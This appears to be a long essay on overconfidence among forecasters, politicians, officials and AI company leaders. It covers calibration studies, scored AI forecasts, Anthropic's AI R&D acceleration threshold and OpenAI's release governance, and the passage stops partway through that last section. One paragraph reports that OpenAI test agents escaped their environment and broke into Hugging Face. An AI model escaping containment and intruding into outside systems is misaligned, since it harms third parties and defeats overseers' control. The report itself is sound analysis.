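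A fairer test is what happened to the superforecasters after the tournament identified them. Some found paid work as forecasters. Tetlock and others set up Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to businesses and governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 project that brought superforecasters together with experts on threats to humanity. The superforecasters went on to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In these roles, accurate forecasters advise decision-makers but don't make the decisions themselves.

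At least one AI company has asked for such advice. In the report it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI said it had recruited forecasters with strong records in competitions to predict how the way it released the model might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. The forecasters had no say in the decision, and OpenAI did not wait. It may have had good reasons, since they were estimating one effect of a delay and the company had others to consider.

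Much less is known about people with proven judgement who take ordinary jobs in government. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, invited unusual applicants, including superforecasters, to work in Downing Street. One of them, Andrew Sabisky, resigned the next month over remarks he had made about race and eugenics, within days of his appointment becoming public. His case shows that a record of accurate forecasts can get someone into government but is a poor substitute for other checks.

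Intelligence agencies would be a natural place to study whether accurate forecasters get promoted, because their analysts make forecasts for a living. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. This could be because the agency promoted its better forecasters or because analysts improved with experience. The study did not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show which. In 2017, Tetlock said the tournaments' effect on American intelligence was "to be determined", though he saw growing interest in keeping score.

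Accuracy may not matter for promotion in universities. *Predicting Experimental Results* asked 208 academic experts to predict how well different ways of motivating people would work in an experiment. Those with more citations or higher academic rank made neither better nor worse predictions than the others, so universities seem to promote people for other reasons, without selecting against good forecasters.

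### People who never apply

Some accurate forecasters may not become leaders because they don't seek the job. In the experiment by Mayoral and colleagues, people who chose not to apply to be leader were less overconfident than those who applied. Tetlock's suggestion that overconfident experts seek attention is consistent with this.

Accurate forecasters may also leave. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI that proved fairly accurate about the next few years. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He is one person, and one forecast doesn't establish that he was well calibrated. But if people who expect trouble are more likely to resign, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, even if the company never penalizes anyone for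 a forecast.

No published study compares forecasting scores with promotions inside an AI company or a government ministry. Some of the necessary records may exist, since Google has run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, at various times since 2005. A company with such records could check whether its best forecasters rose faster or slower than colleagues in similar jobs, applied for senior posts as often, and were more likely to leave. Until someone does this, the closest evidence comes from the analysts, whose careers benefited from accuracy but benefited more from optimism.

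## How confident politicians and officials are, and how they are chosen

Voters can't check most candidates' past forecasts against results, as a brokerage house can with its analysts' earnings forecasts, so they go by speeches, debates and news reports. The winners pick ministers and agency heads, who supervise the officials who test AI models. Researchers have measured how confident politicians and officials are, but have rarely linked this to how those people got their posts.

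### Voters and confident candidates

In April 2016, during the US presidential primaries, Ronay and colleagues surveyed 254 people online about Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Ted Cruz. Participants rated how confident each candidate was and, as a measure of competence, how well the candidate would handle 11 issues, such as the budget deficit and terrorism. They also rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, from 1 to 7. Democrats and Republicans rated only their own party's candidates, and independents rated all four.

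Perceived competence mattered much more than perceived confidence. A candidate gained about 1.7 points on the voting scale if a voter thought them one standard deviation more competent, and about 0.4 points if one standard deviation more confident. Confidence added about 0.6 points for candidates whom voters considered competent and less than 0.2 points for those they considered incompetent.

This is weak evidence that voters choose overconfident people. Nobody measured whether the candidates were overconfident, and "competence" here means how competent voters thought they were. Supporters also tend to rate everything about their candidate favourably, so their support may explain some of the ratings.

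Ronay and colleagues then simulated many elections in which voters kept these tastes. The simulation has 100 candidates, each with a fixed competence *k* and a displayed confidence *c* that can change. Four of them stand in each election. A voter looks at the four in random order and votes for the first one he finds acceptable. He accepts a candidate with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = 0.72*k* + 0.16*c* + 0.09*kc*, with coefficients taken from the survey. After 1,000 people have voted, the three losers copy the winner's confidence, with random errors. Over 2,000 elections, displayed confidence kept rising and more people voted, but the most competent of the four won less and less often.

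The result depends heavily on how the simulated voters decide. Suppose one candidate is a standard deviation more competent than three average rivals, and all four display average confidence. Voters accept her 67% of the time and each rival 50% of the time, so she finishes about 100 votes ahead. If all four displayed confidence 20 standard deviations above average, voters would accept her 99.7% of the time and each rival 96% of the time. Nearly everyone would vote for whichever candidate they saw first, and her expected lead would fall to about 12 votes, which luck could easily overturn. Competence stops mattering mainly because the voters never compare candidates, as real voters can, and because candidates can appear confident without limit, as no real candidate could. Ronay and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction would weaken if voters changed their preferences after electing less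 competent people.

Other experiments suggest that candidates can gain support by acknowledging the limits of their knowledge (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Politicians who communicate with humility are more likely to get votes*). This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people don't mind advisers who give probabilities.

Voters may also reward optimism that politicians don't believe in. Cipullo and Reslow (2022), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that governments publish overly optimistic forecasts of economic growth before elections, and argued that they do so to improve their chances of re-election. A politician's public predictions are therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. Private surveys are better evidence, though they have problems too.

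### Elected politicians

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, asked 139 members of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli parliaments how confident they were of re-election, and compared the answers with how safe their position looked from the previous election. The members' confidence averaged about 74 out of 100. Figures in the study's online appendix imply that roughly two thirds of those who stood again were re-elected, so as a group they were only slightly overconfident. Their electoral safety averaged about 50, so comparing confidence with safety makes them look more overconfident than they were.

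Members who were much more hopeful about re-election than others in equally safe seats tended to take more risks. Sheffer and Loewen tested this with a well-known puzzle in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. The overconfident members were more likely to choose the gamble, but members whose seats were safe were no more likely than others to do so. The link with overconfidence was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured safety by whether the member went on to win.

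Overconfident members were not significantly more likely to be re-elected either. This is one of the few direct tests of whether elections favour overconfident people, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage because it covers only 129 politicians, all of whom had won before.

*Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites*, a 2025 study, found that Swedish local politicians were also too optimistic when asked about their party's chances of getting into government. Opposition politicians and people in leading positions were the most optimistic. Earlier research found that Swedish political leaders have higher cognitive ability than other politicians, so people can be both able and too optimistic. However, the leaders were more prone to optimism than other politicians only when their party had recently gained in the polls. If parties promoted people who were optimistic by nature,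 we would expect the leaders to be more optimistic than other politicians after bad polls too. The researchers think the leaders read too much into good news.

Politicians may also find it harder than other people to give up on a failing project. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with politicians in the same three countries and samples of ordinary citizens. Participants were told about a government that had lent $500 million to small businesses and got back less than it expected. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and promised that this would recover everything. According to the study's supporting materials, 84% of the politicians would have approved the money, compared with 71% of the citizens. The experiment did not measure overconfidence. The politicians may have trusted the department's new promise too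 much after it had already been wrong once, but they may also have been thinking about how a cancelled programme looks to voters.

The politicians were somewhat more likely than the citizens to choose the gamble in the disease puzzle (63% compared with 54%), but with 154 politicians the difference could be due to chance. The wording affected both groups about equally. When the researchers described the programmes in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, the share choosing the gamble rose from 41% to 80% among politicians and from 36% to 71% among citizens.

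Expertise can make politicians more confident. Pereira and Öhberg (2021) found that Swedish politicians with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them. In a second experiment, making politicians feel like experts increased their confidence. Some of this confidence may be justified, since experts often know more than the voters who write to them. But the second experiment suggests that a minister who becomes responsible for AI might grow more confident about it without learning anything new.

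Parliaments can correct their members' mistakes. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) tested legislators on what policy proposals would cost and found their beliefs inaccurate and biased, much like the public's. Their beliefs became more accurate after they received expert research, and by the time they voted on a bill, they seemed to know roughly what it would cost. The study attributes this to the legislature's procedures, because the legislators did not reason better than the public. If this holds generally, a minister's overconfidence matters most in decisions that bypass these procedures.

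### Officials and intelligence analysts

Most of the people who advise ministers are career officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 of them on courses at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. They came from more than 40 countries, and many were officers around the rank of colonel. They estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't depend on a few volunteers.

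When the officials said a statement was 90% likely to be true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit to their scores. Making all their answers less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

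The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A minister who asks whether a new AI model is dangerous may therefore get a higher estimate of the danger than one who asks whether it is safe.

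Friedman gave some of the officials about two minutes of training, a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less certain answers. These officials scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from being more cautious. The trained officials still did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%. They took the survey straight after reading the text, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until their next real decision.

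A survey is different from a real decision, and people who answer 40 questions in a row don't think about each for long. The questions also matter, because a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident, as Moore and Healy's hard quizzes did. The officials were more overconfident than the volunteers in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, but the two groups answered different questions.

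A fairer comparison is with 775 members of the public who took the same survey as one class at the National War College. They were about as overconfident as the officials. This suggests that careers in national security do not strongly select for overconfidence, although they do not seem to correct it either. The comparison can't show what happens at the very top, because most people in the study had not reached it.

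The Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied did much better than Friedman's officials. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), while always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.24. They were underconfident, especially when the question was difficult or important to policymakers. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers scored another set of 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

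The analysts may have done better because forecasting for policymakers was part of their job, and they had time to think and reputations to protect. They may also have had easier questions. One typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, which is usually a safe prediction. Not every agency's analysts did as well. Friedman cites one study in which 199 American intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another in which 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

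An official's overconfidence therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task. A written assessment of an AI model that colleagues have weeks to check would be more like the Canadian forecasts, while an opinion given in a meeting an hour after a company calls would be more like the answers in Friedman's survey. But Friedman warns that group discussion can also make errors worse, especially if the members think alike.

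Few governments know who their best forecasters are, so few could deliberately promote them. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

### How officials who deal with AI get their posts

The main government bodies that test frontier models are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The table shows how people get posts in these bodies and in the offices above them.

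| Post | How people get it |
|---|---|
| Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | The president nominates, and the Senate must approve |
| Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI | The president nominates, and the Senate must approve |
| Head of CAISI | The Department of Commerce chooses, without a Senate vote |
| UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology | The prime minister chooses, by convention from members of Parliament |
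| Staff of the AI Security Institute | Mostly open competition for civil service jobs |
| EU commissioner responsible for technology | A national government proposes, the Commission's president assigns the field, and the European Parliament votes on the whole Commission |
| Staff of the AI Office | EU-wide competitions, fixed-term contracts and loans from national governments |

Presidents and prime ministers usually appoint people whom they trust and who share their aims. Being well known also helps, and Tetlock found that better-known experts tended to be more overconfident. The US Senate and the European Parliament question candidates in public, but a hearing resembles an unstructured interview, and a careful candidate can get through it without making any claim that could later prove wrong. In 2019 the European Parliament rejected three proposed commissioners, mainly over conflicts of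 interest and ethics. Neither the Senate nor the Parliament checks how often a candidate's past predictions came true.

In 2007 the political scientist David Lewis found that US federal programmes run by political appointees got lower marks for management in the government's own ratings than those run by career officials. The appointees had more education and more varied experience, but the marks were related to neither of these. They were related to having worked in the same agency before and to staying in the post longer. Lewis did not measure overconfidence. The marks also did not cover how well managers carried out what voters had asked for, which the appointees may have been better at.

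Career officials usually have to compete for their jobs. A British law of 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. Departments commonly use structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every applicant for examples of past behaviour and score each answer from 1 to 7. Applicants still choose the examples and describe their own part in them.

Overconfidence can help more directly when applicants grade themselves. American agencies have often asked applicants to rate their own skills on a questionnaire and used the ratings to decide who advanced. If two equally skilled engineers applied, and one believed she was an expert while the other thought he was only competent, she might be the only one to get an interview. In June 2020 an executive order barred agencies from relying only on these self-ratings. Tests that someone else marks, such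 as the reasoning tests in the EU's hiring competitions, don't have this problem.

Governments also bring in people from outside, since few civil servants have trained a large AI model. British departments can take on staff, including on loan from companies, for up to two years without an open competition. The United States lets outsiders advise the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. The White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, a venture capital investor, worked on these terms. A 1970 law also lets American agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from companies. The European Commission's seconded experts come mostly from national governments.

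People who come from industry have usually shown that they can do technical work, which is hard to fake for long. But like founders, they have partly selected themselves, and it isn't clear whether this makes the group more hopeful or more worried about AI. An investor who advises a government part-time may be more hopeful than most people. An engineer who gives up a company salary to test models for the government may be more worried than the colleagues who stayed. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute as research director. No study has compared the calibration of people who entered by different routes. Those on short postings may leave before anyone can tell whether their judgements were right.

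## AI leaders' forecasts compared with what happened

The heads of AI companies often talk publicly about what AI will soon do, and some of their deadlines have now passed, which gives us a small test of whether they are overconfident. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them.

### Sixteen forecasts

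The table covers four company heads (Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) and two sceptics. Yann LeCun helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that these networks have basic limits.

Each forecast is a public statement made since 2019 about what AI would do, and either its date has passed or events have already settled it. "Late" means the predicted event happened soon after the predicted date. A statement that something "may" or "could" happen is unscorable, because no outcome would contradict it.

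| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | Right |
| Altman, March 2021 | AI will make new scientific discoveries, but only some time after 2031 | Wrong (too slow) |
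| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change companies' output | Unscorable |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can have novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | Right |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's account |
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's talk with an AI could be like talking to a well-educated person | Right |
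| Amodei, October 2024 | AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could come as early as 2026 | Unscorable |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing essentially all code in a year | Unscorable |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs will "hopefully" be in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
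| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may already be running into limits | Unscorable |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make things up | Right |
| Marcus, January 2025 | AI with the full range of human abilities will not arrive in 2025 | Right |

People repeat bold predictions more often than dull ones, so a list of well-known forecasts probably makes all six people look rasher than they are. Some of the marks are also debatable. Amodei used the word "could" in his forecast for 2023 to 2026, but he then said he thought it could happen in that time, and it did. Hassabis expressed a hope, and in January 2026 he moved the date for his drug company's first trials to the end of that year.

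The four company heads made twelve of these forecasts, nine of which can be scored. Four came true on time, four were wrong and one was late. None of the sixteen forecasts came with a probability, so calculating a Brier score requires guessing what "probably" meant. If the heads had been 80% sure of each of the nine, their score would be 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. A calibrated person who is 80% sure each time would get four or fewer out of nine right only about 2% of the time, compared with about 27% for someone who is 60% sure. The record therefore suggests overconfidence only if the speakers were well over 60% sure.

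Musk was clearly overconfident about robotaxis in 2019, when he said "next year for sure". Tesla started a small robotaxi service in one city in 2025. His forecast about AI surpassing people by the end of 2025 is vaguer, because a model can be better than people at some things and worse at others. Even so, the best models at that point still failed at many things that ordinary office workers do.

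Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on whose code he meant, which he did not specify. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, he said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). His forecast was therefore roughly right for Anthropic but almost certainly wrong for the software industry in 2025.

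In four of their five mistakes, the heads expected something too soon. Three of those four forecasts depended on things outside an AI laboratory, such as city streets, drug trials and the habits of programmers at other companies. The heads did better at forecasting what models would be able to do, and Altman's one mistake there was to expect too little. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days earlier, it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI both set that goal and judged whether it had met it, so the goal was easier to hit than the others. But Altman showed good calibration when he announced the goal, saying that the company might "totally fail".

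The sceptics' record is mixed too. LeCun made the most confident statement in the table, because he said "never" and named a model far beyond any then in existence, "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions within about two years. Marcus's two correct predictions were both that something would not happen within a short time, which is usually the safer bet. His suggestion about limits can't be scored because it includes the word "may", but ChatGPT came out eight months later.

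The biggest disagreements are not yet settled. Pillay reported in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (April 2025) that Altman and Musk expected their systems to do most cognitive work at least as well as people within four years. Musk also expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030. LeCun said in January 2025 that the current kind of language model would be obsolete in three to five years. By 2030 we should know much more about who was overconfident.

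### What calibrated outsiders expected

If company heads are overconfident about AI, people with good forecasting records should have done better on the same subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The first 38 questions have now been resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

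| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, publicly put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, put it above 16%.

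Things with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Anyone who underestimated the general speed of progress would miss all four AI questions, so they aren't four separate tests. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they and the experts both expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

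Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. So a board that chose a typical superforecaster to run an AI company in 2022 would have got someone who was calibrated on most subjects but less accurate about AI than the typical expert.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

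The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that most of its forecasts "fall far short" of what AI company heads were warning about. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and this happened in less than a year. A 60% chance by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, and most of the panel probably thought the later years were likelier.

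The panel answered again in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers two questions on which it differs from the company heads:

- When will artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive? The panel's definition is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job. Experts gave an 80% chance of this before 2100, and if it does happen, their median year is 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.
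- How long a software task will AI be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026? The researchers measured length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model could do 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by December and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

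The experts also gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives at all. Combined with an 80% chance that it does arrive, that makes about a 20% chance by 2039. A company head who expects AI to be able to do most cognitive work by 2029 therefore expects much faster progress than the panel did. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because OpenAI's definition of AGI only requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the panel underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and software, the two subjects where its forecasts can already be checked.

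*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%.

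The two groups agreed fairly well on what AI could already do, and they drew the same link between AI doing more of their work and rising unemployment. They disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Staff see new models before the public does, which would partly justify their confidence. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, as AI Impacts argued, and many employees own shares in their company. The staff's forecasts run to 2030, so we can't yet tell which effect is stronger.

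### Confidence about safety

Someone can be wrong about whether AI is under control even if they correctly predict how capable it will become. Safety claims are harder to score than capability forecasts, but in 2026 outsiders were able to examine one unusually closely.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. A company whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour in each one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

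METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a real figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

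This is weak evidence that people at Anthropic held overconfident beliefs, because the private version shows that they knew how uncertain they were. The public version left out much of that uncertainty, which made the company look further from its own warning line and would have made readers more certain than the writers were.

Estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research are rough. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times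 faster at their own work. The two estimates are compatible, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for it to run.

Outside experts' forecasts were further off than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR published its findings, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The company then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, because of what it expected from future models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic was past the threshold.

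Other parts of the record look more like ordinary overconfidence. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its finding of low risk. It considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes a correction in the August report. Anthropic had discovered a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, the company had been more confident in the safeguard than it should have been. It raised its rating of the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

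OpenAI had a worse surprise in July 2026, when agents it was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company paused parts of its model development. Its staff must have thought the environment was secure enough for the test, and they were wrong, but even a well-calibrated person who accepts a small risk will sometimes be unlucky.

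### The leaders' own warnings

Several AI leaders have told the public that AI could kill everyone, which people who are too sure that AI is safe don't usually do. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pillay reports that in February 2025 Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

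Some senior researchers have been blunter than the heads of their companies. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that his company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, and Google's, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

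Nobody can score these numbers, since a 20% chance of extinction is consistent with any future in which people survive. Short-term accuracy doesn't tell us whom to believe either, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in that tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of paid argument barely changed either group's forecasts.

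A leader can also believe that AI is very dangerous and still be overconfident about handling it. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic to develop AI more safely. Musk started xAI in 2023 because he no longer trusted OpenAI. Each of them thought a new company under his own influence would be safer than the existing ones, but they can't all be the safest. This looks like overplacement, as in Camerer and Lovallo's game.

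The founders reply that a new company is worth starting if it is safe enough to improve the industry, even if it isn't the safest. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and says that a careful company has much more influence if its models are among the best. This argument is coherent and might be true, but it depends on the founders' judgement of their own influence, which nobody can check. A new competitor can also make every company hurry.

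### Belief or salesmanship?

Leaders may also say things they don't fully believe because investors like to hear them. Predicting that AI will soon do most office work helps a company that might sell such AI to raise money. Warnings of extinction are less obviously good for business. If they were simply good advertising, we might expect Nadella and Pichai to use them too. Altman's change in tone fits the sales explanation better, though he might have changed his mind. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and shortly before his dismissal in November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

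Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' podcast remarks, because companies have to give something up to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's list of steps he says were commercially costly, including supporting a California AI safety law, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps cost the company a good deal but thinks it had little choice in several cases. The critic Amodei was answering listed other actions, including Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop a promise to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe. According to Alex Bores, a New York legislator, OpenAI has asked for outside restraint while trying to weaken or defeat state bills that would require independent audits.

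Statements in a securities filing are useful here because false ones can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic probably would not tell prospective shareholders that it had crossed a danger threshold unless its managers believed it, although lawyers tend to exaggerate dangers in such filings to cover every risk.

The company heads' confidence looks most justified in their forecasts of AI capability. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters and most experts did, and so far they have been closer to the truth. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look well informed when progress is fast. To tell insight from habitual optimism, we would need to see whether they could also predict a slowdown.

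On that evidence, I'd call Musk overconfident about dates and the other three lab heads only slightly too optimistic about how quickly the world would use what their labs could build.

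## Who approves the release of a frontier model

A leader who is too sure of his company's safety work can do the most harm when he decides whether to release a model. Five groups can influence that decision: the staff who test the model, an internal safety group, the chief executive and his deputies, the board, and the government. Any of the other groups could correct an overconfident chief executive, but only if they learn about the problem in time and have the power to stop him.

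### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules for models that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as killing or badly injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

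Staff run automated tests on each model the rules cover and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group can ask for deeper tests, and it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then sends a recommendation to the chief executive, who makes the final decision or delegates it. He can accept the remaining risks and can act without the group's advice. The leadership also picks the group's chair and members, who serve for one year at a time.

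The group can therefore warn an overconfident chief executive but cannot stop him. Employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company tells the public its reasons for a release but need not mention that the group disagreed.

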